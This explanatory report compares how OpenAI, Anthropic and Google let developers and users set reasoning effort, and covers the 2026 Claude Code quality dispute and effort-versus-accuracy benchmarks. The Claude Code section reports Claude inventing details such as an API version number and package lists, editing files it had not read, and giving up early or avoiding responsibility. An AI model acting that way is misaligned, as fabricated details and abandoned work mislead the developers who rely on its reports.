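The router was still in use in February 2026, when The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) described how it could select the fast model, Instant. By June, ChatGPT had a menu with Instant, Thinking and Pro, plus a switch for automatic selection that was on by default. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just made it easier to pick the right model* called the choice between Standard and Extended a "hidden setting" because users had to hover over Thinking to find it.

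OpenAI has since made the levels more prominent by putting them on a slider for paying users. These were the choices on each plan as of 27 November 2026.

| Plan | Choices above Instant |
|---|---|
| Free and Go | Think |
| Plus | Medium, High |
| Pro, Business and Enterprise | Medium, High, Extra High, Pro |

OpenAI describes Medium as standard thinking and High as extended thinking, which suggests these are new names for the old Standard and Extended options. It does not say which API settings they correspond to, so Medium in ChatGPT may not be the same as medium in the API.

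Free and Go users have no slider, but they can select Think for harder questions. This option came to the web version in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI's pages differ on which model these users get. *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced GPT-6 Luna for these plans in October, but the help page from late November lists GPT-5.6 Luna for both ordinary replies and Think.

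ChatGPT Voice once had its own Instant, Medium and High levels, but since September 2026 it has used the same model and effort controls as text chat for searches and harder questions.

On the Plus and Pro plans, Instant no longer switches automatically to a higher thinking level when a request is complex. OpenAI notes that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" doesn't change the level either, so users have to move the slider. Business users can still turn on a setting called Higher intelligence, which lets ChatGPT add thinking while Instant is selected.

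ChatGPT can still lower the level on its own when a user runs out of allowance. On the $200 Pro plan, a user who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro gets GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium instead.

### What "medium" means after an upgrade

If OpenAI's commercial models learn their effort levels during training, as gpt-oss did, then the amount of reasoning at "medium" depends on how each model was trained and may differ in a new model.

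Developers who don't set an effort level can see the largest changes when they switch models, because the default varies. An application that relied on the default would have used medium effort on GPT-5, no reasoning on GPT-5.1, and medium effort again on GPT-5.5, even if the developer changed only the model name.

Setting the level explicitly prevents this, but it does not keep the amount of reasoning constant. OpenAI advises developers moving from GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 to test both their current level and the one below it, because the newer model can often match the old results with fewer tokens. For example, medium on GPT-5.6 may be enough for a task that needed high on GPT-5.5. A developer who keeps the old level might pay for reasoning the task no longer needs.

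Such a change is easy to miss because an application that sends `medium` keeps working after the upgrade, even if its answers, speed and costs have changed. By contrast, an application that sends `none` to GPT-6 Astra fails at once, and the developer has to fix it.

Other defaults can change at the same time. In a conversation with several turns, GPT-5.5 normally doesn't use its reasoning from earlier turns, while GPT-5.6 reuses it if it is available. Differences between the two models at medium effort may therefore partly reflect how much earlier reasoning each can use. Developers can remove this difference by setting GPT-5.6 to use only the current turn's reasoning.

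ChatGPT users may not know their model has been upgraded. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6, it moved people who had selected "Latest" to the new model at the same thinking level. For Enterprise users, OpenAI says the model behind Instant can change as newer models arrive.

In October 2026, OpenAI also changed one of the presets in ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT for longer tasks such as preparing documents. Some Plus and Pro users who had been offered GPT-6.1 Sol at Light now saw GPT-6.1 Terra at Medium. The effort label was one level higher but the model was cheaper, so users couldn't tell from the new label alone whether to expect more reasoning or better answers.

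## Anthropic: from token budgets to effort levels

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had an optional mode called extended thinking, in which developers set a thinking budget in tokens. This was Anthropic's first control over reasoning. Its newest models reject any request that contains a thinking budget, and in some of them reasoning can't be turned off. Developers instead choose an effort level, and the model determines how much to reason on each request.

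### The thinking budget

Claude models up to Opus 4.5 reason before answering only if the developer turns extended thinking on. The thinking budget must be at least 1,024 tokens and normally has to be lower than the output cap.

An example request from Anthropic asks Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether infinitely many prime numbers leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. It sets a thinking budget of 10,000 tokens and caps total output, including thinking, at 16,000. If Claude keeps to the budget, at least 6,000 tokens remain for the answer.

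The budget may exceed the cap when Claude reasons between tool calls, because the budget then covers all the reasoning in the turn, not just in one request.

Anthropic suggests starting with a thinking budget near the minimum for simple tasks and at 16,000 tokens or more for complex ones, and warns that each further increase tends to help less. It recommends batch processing for budgets above 32,000 tokens, because a single request can run long enough for the connection to time out.

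With a fixed budget, Claude reasons on every request, including trivial ones. A developer whose application receives both greetings and difficult proofs must either accept this or write code to sort the requests first.

### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5

Anthropic introduced the effort setting with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) describes three levels: low, medium and high. The thinking budget remained as a separate control that set the depth of reasoning, while effort affected the whole response.

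Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with adaptive thinking, in which the model decides whether to reason and for how long. Developers could still send a budget, but Anthropic advised against it and announced that it would remove the option in a later model. It did so with Opus 4.7, released in April.

To move to the new system on Opus 4.8, developers have to delete the token budget and turn on adaptive thinking. The second step is easy to miss, and without it the model answers without reasoning. Anthropic changed this with Opus 5 in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, reasoning is on by default, and developers can turn it off only at high effort or below.

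| Model | Thinking budget | Adaptive thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | No |
| Opus 4.5 | Yes, alongside effort | No |
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Yes, but Anthropic advises against it | Optional |
| Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | Returns an error | Optional |
| Opus 5 | Returns an error | On by default, with an off switch at high effort or below |
| Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 | Returns an error | Always on |

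When thinking is "always on", the model still decides when and how much to think, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, but a request to disable thinking returns an error. Researchers therefore can't run these models with reasoning switched off as a baseline. The nearest substitute is low effort, where the model may still reason about harder questions.

The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* compares that model with the current lineup. As of 23 November, the default effort was high for Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5, and medium for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Fable is the most expensive of these lines and Haiku the cheapest, but the defaults don't simply rise with price.

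Anthropic doesn't always recommend the default effort level. Sonnet 4.6 defaults to high effort, but Anthropic recommended medium for most applications and told developers to set the level themselves to avoid unexpected delays.

Older models and their older controls remain in use. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, lets people choose a model by a short name such as "sonnet". On 22 November 2026, that name meant Sonnet 5.5 through Anthropic's API but Sonnet 4.5 through Amazon's cloud service, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*. Sonnet 4.5 takes a thinking budget and has no effort setting, so two people who choose "sonnet" may have different controls.

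### What effort changes besides reasoning

Effort also affects the visible reply and tool calls, so it works even when reasoning is off. In its June 2026 documentation, Anthropic presents this as an advantage, since tool calls can make up a large part of the cost of a long task.

At lower effort, Claude tends to make fewer tool calls and to combine several operations into one. It starts work without announcing a plan and confirms briefly when it finishes. At higher effort, it may explain the plan first, make more calls, summarise its changes in detail and put more comments in the code.

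Suppose a developer asks Claude to rename a function that several files use. At low effort, Claude might edit the file it was given and stop. At high effort, it might search for every use of the function, edit each one and run the tests. The high-effort result could be better because Claude read more of the code, even if it didn't reason more carefully about each line.

Comparisons between effort levels on tasks with tools therefore don't isolate the effect of longer reasoning. An experiment on a question that needs no tools comes closer to isolating it.

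Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* uses the same distinction to diagnose failures. It recommends raising the effort if Claude skipped a file, didn't run the tests or gave up partway through. It recommends a more capable model if Claude had all the relevant information, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong.

### The five levels

Anthropic has added two levels to the original three. Max was available on Opus 4.6, and xhigh, which sits between high and max, was introduced with Opus 4.7. These are Anthropic's descriptions from July 2026, with the uses it suggested in June.

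| Level | Reasoning | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| low | As little as possible, and none on simple tasks | Simple work where speed and cost matter most |
| medium | Moderate, and sometimes none on simple questions | Tasks that need a balance of speed, cost and quality |
| high | Nearly always, and deep on complex tasks | Complex reasoning and difficult programming |
| xhigh | Always, with extended exploration | Programming and tool-using tasks of more than 30 minutes |
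| max | Always, with no constraint on depth | The hardest problems |

The descriptions give no token counts, and models vary in how strictly they follow them. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 kept to the lower levels more closely than Opus 4.6 did. At low and medium effort, Opus 4.7 did what was asked and little more.

For Opus 4.7, Anthropic recommended starting at xhigh for programming and tool-using work, and moving to max only if the developer's own tests still showed room for improvement. It warned that max costs much more for a small gain on most tasks. On some tasks, such as producing output in a fixed format, max can make the model overthink.

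At xhigh and max, Anthropic also suggested an output cap of about 64,000 tokens as a starting point.

### Changing the reasoning through the prompt

Developers can also influence adaptive thinking with plain-language instructions, which apply to a whole conversation when placed in the system prompt. To encourage reasoning, Anthropic suggests "This task involves multistep reasoning. Think carefully before responding." To discourage it, Anthropic suggests telling Claude to reason only when this will meaningfully improve the answer and otherwise to respond directly.

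The user's message can do the same for a single turn. Adding "Answer directly without deliberating" makes reasoning less likely on that reply. A program that runs a long task could add this sentence to routine confirmations and ask the model to think hard in the planning steps.

Anthropic recommends changing the effort level before trying a prompt instruction, because small changes in an instruction's wording can alter its effect. It also advises developers to run a sample of requests with and without the instruction, checking how often Claude reasons, how many tokens it uses and whether the answers get worse.

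One advantage of instructions in the latest message over the effort setting is that they leave the prompt cache intact. Changing the effort level breaks the cache, as it does with OpenAI's models. With Anthropic's models, this happens because the company's software writes the effort value into the prompt. Setting the default level explicitly has the same effect as leaving the setting out, so it doesn't break the cache.

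Changing the thinking budget also invalidated the cache. In Anthropic's demonstration with Sonnet 4.6, the first request stored 1,370 tokens in the cache and the second reused all of them. The third request raised the budget from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, so it reused none and had to store the 1,370 tokens again.

The cost becomes noticeable in long conversations. At Opus 5 prices, reading 100,000 tokens from the cache costs 5 cents, while storing them again for five minutes costs 62.5 cents. Anthropic therefore advised developers in July 2026 to keep the same effort level throughout a conversation. It later gave Fable 5.1 a per-message effort setting so that developers could change the level partway through.

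### What developers gained and lost

Anthropic argues that adaptive thinking lets the model use reasoning where it helps. A simple factual question may need no reasoning, and one step of a long programming task may need far more than the next, but a fixed budget sets the same limit in every case.

In April 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, made the stronger claim that adaptive thinking "tends to work better than fixed thinking budgets across the board". He was posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny and gave no figures.

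The weakness of the approach is that the model has to judge how hard a request is before working on it. Cherny found apparent misjudgements when he read five session transcripts from a user who had complained about Claude Code. In another comment as bcherny, he reported that every request had gone out at high effort, yet Claude had not reasoned at all on some turns and had invented details on them, including a version number for a payment company's API and a list of software packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct.

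Five transcripts from one dissatisfied user show that high effort on Opus 4.6 didn't guarantee any reasoning on a particular turn, but they can't show how common the problem was. Cherny suggested a setting that turned off adaptive thinking and gave the model a fixed reasoning budget. That option presumably depended on Opus 4.6 still accepting budgets, which later models don't.

Developers also lost a number they could plan around, because Anthropic's newer models offer no equivalent to token budgets. Anthropic acknowledges that budgets are still useful for work that needs predictable response times or precise control over the cost of reasoning.

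Anthropic's migration guide replaces the request that has a budget of 10,000 tokens and a cap of 16,000 with one that keeps the cap and sets effort to high. On Opus 5.5, at $20 per million output tokens, the cap would limit the output cost to 32 cents. But the model could use 15,000 tokens for reasoning and leave only 1,000 for the answer.

Anthropic treats the old token budget as a target too, so developers gave up only an approximate limit on reasoning. The strict limit on total output hasn't changed. The loss matters most to developers who need similar response times across requests. Adaptive thinking may be an improvement for those who mainly want a lower bill, since easy requests no longer trigger unnecessary reasoning.

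### Controls in the Claude apps

In the Claude apps, a menu beside the send button sets both the model and the effort level. Anthropic's help page *更改模型、工作量和思考设置* (September 2026) lists Low, Medium, High, Extra high and Max, but Extra high requires Opus 4.7 or a newer model. The menu marks each model's recommended level as "Default". A later version of the page adds Fable 5.2 and the 5.5 models.

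People can change the level during a conversation, and the new level applies from Claude's next response. On Enterprise plans, administrators can remove some levels. According to *Claude Opus 4.8 Effort Settings*, a guide on FindSkill.ai, the control is available even on the free plan, and the chat app sets Opus 4.8 to high by default.

The apps have a separate switch for thinking. With effort at high and thinking off, Claude aims for a thorough response but doesn't reason before giving it. On Opus 5, the switch can't turn thinking off, but developers can turn it off through the API at high effort or below.

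### Claude Code's default in March 2026

Anthropic's default effort level matters because many people never change it. In early 2026, Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code, which reads and edits a developer's files and runs commands. Users then complained for weeks about the quality of its work.

When Opus 4.6 came to Claude Code in February, the default effort level was high. Some users then reported that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic lowered the default to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* dates the change to 4 March, while Cherny gave 3 March.

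In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. It also avoided the occasional very long waits and let subscribers do more within their usage limits. Anthropic's account includes no scores or times, so outsiders can't judge how much capability was lost.

The change affected Claude Code but not the API. When no effort level was set, Opus 4.6 now defaulted to medium in Claude Code and still defaulted to high through the API.

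Anthropic announced the new default in a dialog box inside Claude Code. Cherny said the dialog gave users a chance to opt out, and that the program displayed the effort level the first few times they opened it. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), he also posted on X on 6 March that users could change the setting at any time and that Claude Code would remember their choice.

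One developer on Hacker News still learned of the new default only after output quality had dropped, and estimated the loss at about a day's work. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-April that Pro subscribers couldn't change the default in Claude's desktop app or in Cowork, another Anthropic application.

As complaints grew, Anthropic made the setting more visible, with notices at startup and a selector on the screen. It also brought back "ultrathink", which users can type in a message to get high effort for one turn. Most users stayed on medium anyway. Medium may have suited them, but people also often keep a default without considering it.

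### The analysis of 6,852 sessions

The most detailed complaint came from a user who had kept logs. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Stella Laurenzo filed it on Claude Code's GitHub page on 2 April under a title that called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), a copy of the analysis on another GitHub account, covers 6,852 session files from four projects between 30 January and 1 April. Claude wrote the analysis from the logs.

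Its main claim is that Claude's reasoning had shrunk by about two-thirds before the end of February. The files contained 17,871 blocks of reasoning, but only 7,146 still had readable text, because Claude Code had stopped saving the text during March.

The analysis estimated the length of the missing text from the signature, an encoded string that accompanies each block. In the blocks that still had text, longer signatures went with longer reasoning, with a correlation of 0.971 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). The analysis equated a signature of 1,464 characters with about 553 characters of reasoning, which implies about 0.38 characters of reasoning per character of signature.

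| Period in 2026 | Estimated median length of a block | Change from the first period |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 8 February | 2,200 characters | |
| Late February | 720 characters | −67% |
| 1 to 5 March | 560 characters | −75% |
| From 12 March | 600 characters | −73% |

At about four characters per token, the median block went from roughly 550 tokens to 180 by late February.

All the reasoning text in the logs was readable until 4 March, so anyone with the files could check the February decline without the estimate. The estimate is less reliable for the later blocks because it assumes that the relationship between signature and text stayed the same after Anthropic changed how Claude Code handled the text. Even the readable text was probably a summary of the reasoning, in which case the figures show the length of the summaries.

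The analysis also found that Claude read 6.6 files for every edit in the first two weeks, but 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and the user interrupted it more than six times as often per tool call. These counts don't depend on signatures, and they fit the complaint that Claude had begun changing code before understanding it.

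These figures don't show that shorter reasoning was the cause, because the work had changed too. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time. In early March the user ran five to ten or more, across ten projects. The percentages imply only about 1,160 edits in the first two weeks, compared with about 14,900 between 8 and 23 March. Some of the difference may come from the new projects.

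According to the report, a script that the user wrote to stop Claude from giving up early or avoiding responsibility ran 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. This is even weaker evidence, because the user wrote the script in response to that behaviour, adding each phrase after a particular incident. The count for the earlier weeks may be zero only because the script didn't exist yet.

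### Anthropic's explanation and the open dispute

The report blamed the quality problems on a change that hid the reasoning text. The change spread to all of the user's sessions between 5 and 12 March. Cherny replied that it affected only the display, and that Claude reasoned as much as before. He offered two other explanations for the 67% decline: the move to adaptive thinking with Opus 4.6, which he dated to 9 February, and the medium effort default.

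The medium default took effect in March, so it can't explain a decline that had already happened by late February. On the report's own figures, the median block shrank from 720 characters in late February to 600 after 12 March. The new default could account for at most that smaller drop.

Adaptive thinking fits the dates much better. The report's first period ended on 8 February, the day before Cherny's date for the switch, so the report probably compares two models as well as two ways of allocating reasoning. The switch could also have lowered the median block length without reducing Claude's total reasoning over a task, because adaptive thinking lets Claude reason between tool calls automatically, which could split the same amount of reasoning into many short blocks.

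Anthropic published a fuller account in late April that traced the complaints to three changes, none of which was adaptive thinking. The first was the medium-effort default, which the company called "the wrong tradeoff".

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 February | Claude Code adopts adaptive thinking with Opus 4.6, according to Cherny |
| Late February | benvanik estimates that blocks of reasoning are 67% shorter |
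| 3 or 4 March | Anthropic lowers the default from high to medium |
| 26 March | A software fault begins discarding earlier reasoning in some sessions |
| 7 April | Anthropic restores the high default |
| 10 April | Anthropic fixes the fault |
| 16 April | Anthropic adds an instruction that limits the length of Claude's messages |
| 20 April | Anthropic removes the instruction |

The fault of 26 March came from an attempt to save money. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. But Claude Code cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made earlier choices. This made Claude forgetful and repetitive at any effort level.

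The instruction of 16 April limited Claude's final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and its text between tool calls to 25 words. In later tests with more varied tasks, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 that Anthropic's earlier tests had missed.

These problems overlapped and affected different users, so the complaints aren't enough to tell how much harm the medium default did by itself. Anthropic said it restored high effort because users preferred it, and the change is evidence that they did. When Opus 4.7 came out nine days later, its default in Claude Code was xhigh.

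The report's author, posting as noxa in the same Hacker News thread, rejected Cherny's explanations and claimed that Anthropic was varying the amount of reasoning with server load and had hidden the reasoning text to conceal this. Claude was reasoning at about a tenth of its former depth, according to noxa, even with effort at max and adaptive thinking off. If those settings were in force throughout, neither of Cherny's explanations would apply.

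The published analysis supports this only weakly. It puts the estimated length in late March at about 27% of the early level, well above a tenth. After 8 March the estimated length varied more from hour to hour, which the report presents as a sign of rationing. But the longest median, at 1 a.m., came from only 13 blocks, and the report has no data on how busy Anthropic's computers were. And blocks were longer during Californian working hours than in the evening and at night.

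Anthropic denies the accusation. It told Axios that the changes to reasoning were unrelated to a shortage of computing power, and it wrote in its April account that it never intentionally degrades its models. Outsiders could not check this because the logs no longer contained the reasoning text.

The report asked Anthropic to show users how many reasoning tokens each request consumes. By July 2026, the API's usage record included that number. The same count for the February and March sessions would show whether Claude had reasoned less in total or only in shorter blocks, but not why.

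## Google: from thinking budgets to thinking levels

Google, like Anthropic, first had developers set a number of tokens and later moved to named levels. Its Gemini 2.5 models take a thinking budget. Since Gemini 3, released in November 2025, developers have chosen a thinking level, which is Google's name for an effort level. Gemini 3 models still accept the old budget, whereas Anthropic's newest models reject it.

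### The numeric budget of Gemini 2.5

A positive budget sets roughly how many tokens the model should spend on reasoning. A budget of zero turns reasoning off, and a budget of −1 lets the model decide how much to reason based on the complexity of the request, which Google calls dynamic thinking. Google gives these ranges for the three main models.

| Model | Positive budgets allowed | Accepts 0 (off) | If the developer sets nothing |
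|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 128 to 32,768 | No | Automatic |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Up to 24,576 | Yes | Automatic |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 512 to 24,576 | Yes | No reasoning |

Gemini 2.5 Pro always reasons. The closest it comes to a baseline without reasoning is a budget of 128 tokens, or about 96 words.

When the budget is left on automatic, the model uses at most 8,192 thinking tokens by default, according to Google Cloud's *Thinking*, the guide for businesses that use Gemini through Google's cloud service. That is a quarter of the most a developer can set by hand for 2.5 Pro. Google Cloud also lists Flash-Lite as automatic by default, while Google's developer guide lists it as off, so the same request may lead to reasoning on one service and none on the other.

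Google Cloud warns that "reasoning-style text" may appear in the output even with a thinking budget of 0, presumably because the model then reasons in the visible reply. An experiment that compares reasoning on with reasoning off should check for this.

Google recommends no reasoning for simple factual questions and classification, and a high budget for difficult mathematics and programming. Its examples of hard tasks include the first problem of the 2025 AIME, which asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7, which equals 9(b + 7) − 56. So b + 7 must divide 56, which leaves only b = 21 and b = 49, and the sum is 70. The solution is short, but a developer who sets a budget in advance has to guess how much reasoning the model will need to find it.

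### Target or limit

Google describes the budget as a soft limit that a model may overflow, so it is a target. These descriptions include no figures for how often models exceed the budget or by how much.

Google Cloud's sample code contains the closest thing to a measurement. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash used 885, 886 and 908 reasoning tokens in three runs to solve x² + 4x + 4 = 0. The model might have used about 900 tokens without the budget, so these runs don't show that the budget restrained it. Three runs on one easy equation also can't show how the model behaves on a problem that needs more tokens than its budget.

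The output cap is still the only strict limit. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, its infrastructure enforces the cap without changing how the model allocates its reasoning. Google therefore advises developers to save money or time by lowering the thinking level instead of setting a small cap.

### Named levels from Gemini 3

Gemini 3 Pro launched with two levels, low and high, and Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* marked medium as "coming soon". Gemini 3 Flash, released in December 2025, added medium and a new lowest level, minimal. These were the levels for the main text models in September 2026.

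| Model | Levels accepted | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | low, high | high |
| Gemini 3 Flash | minimal, low, medium, high | high |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low, medium, high | high |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite | minimal, low, medium, high | minimal |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash | minimal, low, medium, high | medium |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash | low, medium, high | medium |

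At the "minimal" thinking level, the model doesn't reason on most requests, but Google warns that it may reason briefly about a complex task. Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash return an error if a developer requests "minimal", so "low" is their lowest setting.

The default thinking level for Flash models fell from high in Gemini 3 Flash to medium in Gemini 3.5 Flash, and some documentation was not updated. In August 2026, Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* still gave high as the default for Gemini 3, and LangChain, a software library that many developers use to call models, lists high for Gemini 3 and later. Someone who relied on either page could run 3.5 Flash at medium and report the results as high.

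### Automatic adjustment within a level

Google says a thinking level controls the maximum depth of reasoning, and the model adjusts how much it reasons within that limit to suit the request. On Firebase, its platform for app developers, Google explains that a high level lets the model think more "if needed". A simple question, such as where DeepMind was founded, may therefore use very few reasoning tokens even at the high level.

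In a sample response in Google's guide, Gemini 3.8 Flash worked out which of three people lived in which of three houses from three clues. It used 297 tokens for reasoning and 171 for the answer. The request set no level, so the model ran at its default, medium. A harder puzzle at medium might take thousands of tokens.

Google calls the levels "relative allowances for thinking rather than strict token guarantees", and its guides don't give a number of tokens for any of them. A developer therefore can't tell whether a model has gone past its "maximum", Google's term, which sounds stricter than the words OpenAI and Anthropic use for effort.

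Google is less clear about how freely the models adjust their thinking at the lower levels. Its table labels only the high level as "dynamic", but the text above it describes automatic adjustment as the default for Gemini models.

### Old settings on new models

If a developer sends the wrong kind of setting, the result depends on the model and the interface. Google has an older interface, generateContent, and a newer one, the Interactions API.

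| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Budget sent to a Gemini 3 model | Accepted, but Google warns of "unexpected performance" on Gemini 3 Pro |
| Level sent to a Gemini 2.5 model through generateContent | Error on Google Cloud |
| Level sent to a Gemini 2.5 model through the Interactions API | Accepted: low, medium or high |
| Budget and level sent together to a Gemini 3 model | Error on Google Cloud |

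The first case is the easiest to overlook because the program keeps running. Google Cloud's own Python sample still sends a budget of 1,024 tokens to Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the third case, Google doesn't say which budgets low, medium and high correspond to on a 2.5 model, so results from the two interfaces are hard to compare.

Software between the developer and Google can hide these differences. If a developer sets both a budget and a level, LangChain uses the level, whereas Google Cloud would return an error.

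Vercel runs a gateway that gives developers one interface to many companies' models, with a shared effort setting. On Gemini 3 models, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Google and Vertex Reasoning* (September 2026), the gateway keeps low as low and converts every other effort level to high. A developer who asks for minimal to get a quick answer therefore gets high, the slowest setting. To get minimal or medium, the developer has to use Google's own parameter.

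Vercel's rule may date from the launch of Gemini 3 Pro, which had no medium thinking level. According to Google Cloud's *Get started with Gemini 3*, requests in OpenAI's format that specified medium effort also ran at high.

Google also sometimes redirects requests from one model to another. On 8 October 2026, it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, which has the same thinking levels and the same default. A larger change takes effect on 1 December, when requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash will go to 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

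By default, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasons when needed, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite uses the minimal thinking level. Unless Google adjusts the redirected requests, an application that never set a thinking budget will therefore get almost no reasoning. An application that did set one will send a numeric budget to a Gemini 3 model, which Google advises against.

### Google's reason for the change

Google's stated reason for the change is simplicity. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) announced the new setting under "Simplified parameters for thinking control". Google Cloud's guide also describes levels as a simpler way to configure the budget. Neither source claims that levels produce better answers than budgets, whereas Boris Cherny did make that claim for Anthropic's adaptive thinking.

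The choice did become simpler, since Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts 32,641 different positive budgets and Gemini 3 Pro launched with two levels. Few developers can tell in advance whether a task needs 3,000 tokens or 6,000, so most of those budgets were probably of little use. Basu Mallick and Schmid also said the update gave developers more control over reasoning, which is less convincing because developers who had tuned a budget to meet a time limit could no longer adjust it as finely.

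The same post strongly recommends leaving temperature at its default of 1.0 on Gemini 3 Pro, so a researcher who wants more repeatable answers shouldn't count on lowering it. This also applies to OpenAI's GPT-6 models.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on 13 October 2026. CoinGape's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities* reports that its specifications include multiple levels of reasoning effort, but doesn't name the levels or the default. The tables in Google's September guides stop at Gemini 3.8 Flash. Vercel warns developers not to assume that a new Gemini model has the same levels or default as an older one. Developers have good reason to follow that advice, since the newer Flash models no longer offer the minimal level.

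Argon can generate up to 1 million tokens in a response, nearly eight times as many as GPT-6 Astra, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. According to Releasebot, output tokens, including reasoning, will cost $20 per million after the introductory rate ends on 30 November. A response that reached the limit would then cost $20, so developers who raise Argon's effort level have more reason than usual to set a lower output cap.

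### Choices in the Gemini app

The Gemini app offers simpler controls than the API, and Google has rearranged them several times. When Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, users could pick Fast or Thinking, and Thinking ran the Pro model. A month later the app had three options, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app adds 3 Flash ‘Fast’ and ‘Thinking’ models, with 3 ‘Pro’* (2025).

| Option | Model | Google's description |
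|---|---|---|
| Fast | Gemini 3 Flash | "Answers quickly" |
| Thinking | Gemini 3 Flash | "Solves complex problems" |
| Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | "Thinks longer for advanced math & code" |

Fast and Thinking now used the same model, so a user could compare them to see roughly what more reasoning added. Switching from Thinking to Pro also changed the model.

In May 2026, Google added a second menu called "Thinking level", with the choices Standard and Extended (Android Authority, 2026). The menu appeared only for users who had selected Fast or Pro, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Extended’ thinking level, new 3rd-party app integrations*. For a time, someone who wanted more reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash could either choose Thinking or stay on Fast and choose Extended, but could not tell from the names which would reason longer.

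Google later made both levels free for all users on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite. PhoneArena's *Gemini’s new thinking modes are now free for everyone* reports that Extended uses up a user's allowance faster. Android Authority's *Gemini app's latest UI change makes it easier to set up thinking* (2026) reports that in late July Google removed the word "Standard" from the menu and left a single option, "Extended thinking". With that option off, Gemini still used Standard.

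Subscribers to the paid AI Pro and Ultra plans can also choose Gemini 4 Argon. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon just landed in the Gemini model picker* advises most people to stay with the lighter models and complains that users can't easily tell which tasks justify a more powerful one. Extended thinking has the same problem, since users have to judge how hard a question is before seeing the model's attempt.

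### Deep Think

Unlike the other options, Deep Think works on several lines of reasoning at once, which Google calls parallel thinking. For the Gemini 2.5 version, described in *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, Google also used reinforcement learning to encourage the model to use longer reasoning paths. Ultra subscribers could use the Gemini 3 version by selecting Deep Think beside the text box and Gemini 3 Pro in the model menu.

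If Standard fails on a problem and Deep Think solves it, the user can't tell whether longer reasoning or several parallel attempts made the difference. The same is true of OpenAI's pro mode.

Google attributes Gemini 3 Deep Think's results, including 45.1% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, to the model's parallel reasoning. The model could also run code during that test, so the score doesn't show how much parallel reasoning alone contributed.

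## Accuracy on questions with a checkable answer

The effect of effort level on accuracy is easiest to measure when each question has a known answer. Researchers give one model the same questions at several levels and compare the scores. A higher level more than doubles the share of correct answers in some of these experiments, but makes almost no difference or lowers the score in others.

The task explains only part of this variation. A higher effort level sometimes adds very little reasoning, and sometimes adds so much that the model runs out of tokens before it can answer.

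### More effort, more searches

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss models on 830 questions that usually take many searches to answer. The models searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, so every run had the same material, which isn't guaranteed on the live web. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. These are the results with the better of two search tools.

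| Model | Effort | Correct answers | Searches per question | Relevant documents found | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | low | 24.94% | 2.21 | 22.50% | 40.96% |
| gpt-oss-120b | medium | 37.59% | 9.64 | 43.45% | 41.77% |
| gpt-oss-120b | high | 42.89% | 18.35 | 52.63% | 40.34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | low | 13.37% | 1.87 | 17.37% | 36.34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | medium | 29.88% | 13.64 | 41.31% | 35.99% |
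| gpt-oss-20b | high | 34.58% | 23.87 | 49.29% | 27.81% |

With 830 questions, gains of 18 and 21 percentage points are far too large to be due to chance. But the models also searched 8 to 13 times as often at high effort as at low, so the gains don't come from longer reasoning alone.

The searches probably matter more. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers, got 93% of the questions right when Chen and colleagues gave it all the relevant documents, but only 35% when it had to find them with the same search tool. Most of the difficulty is therefore in finding the documents, and a model that stops after two searches rarely has the documents it needs.

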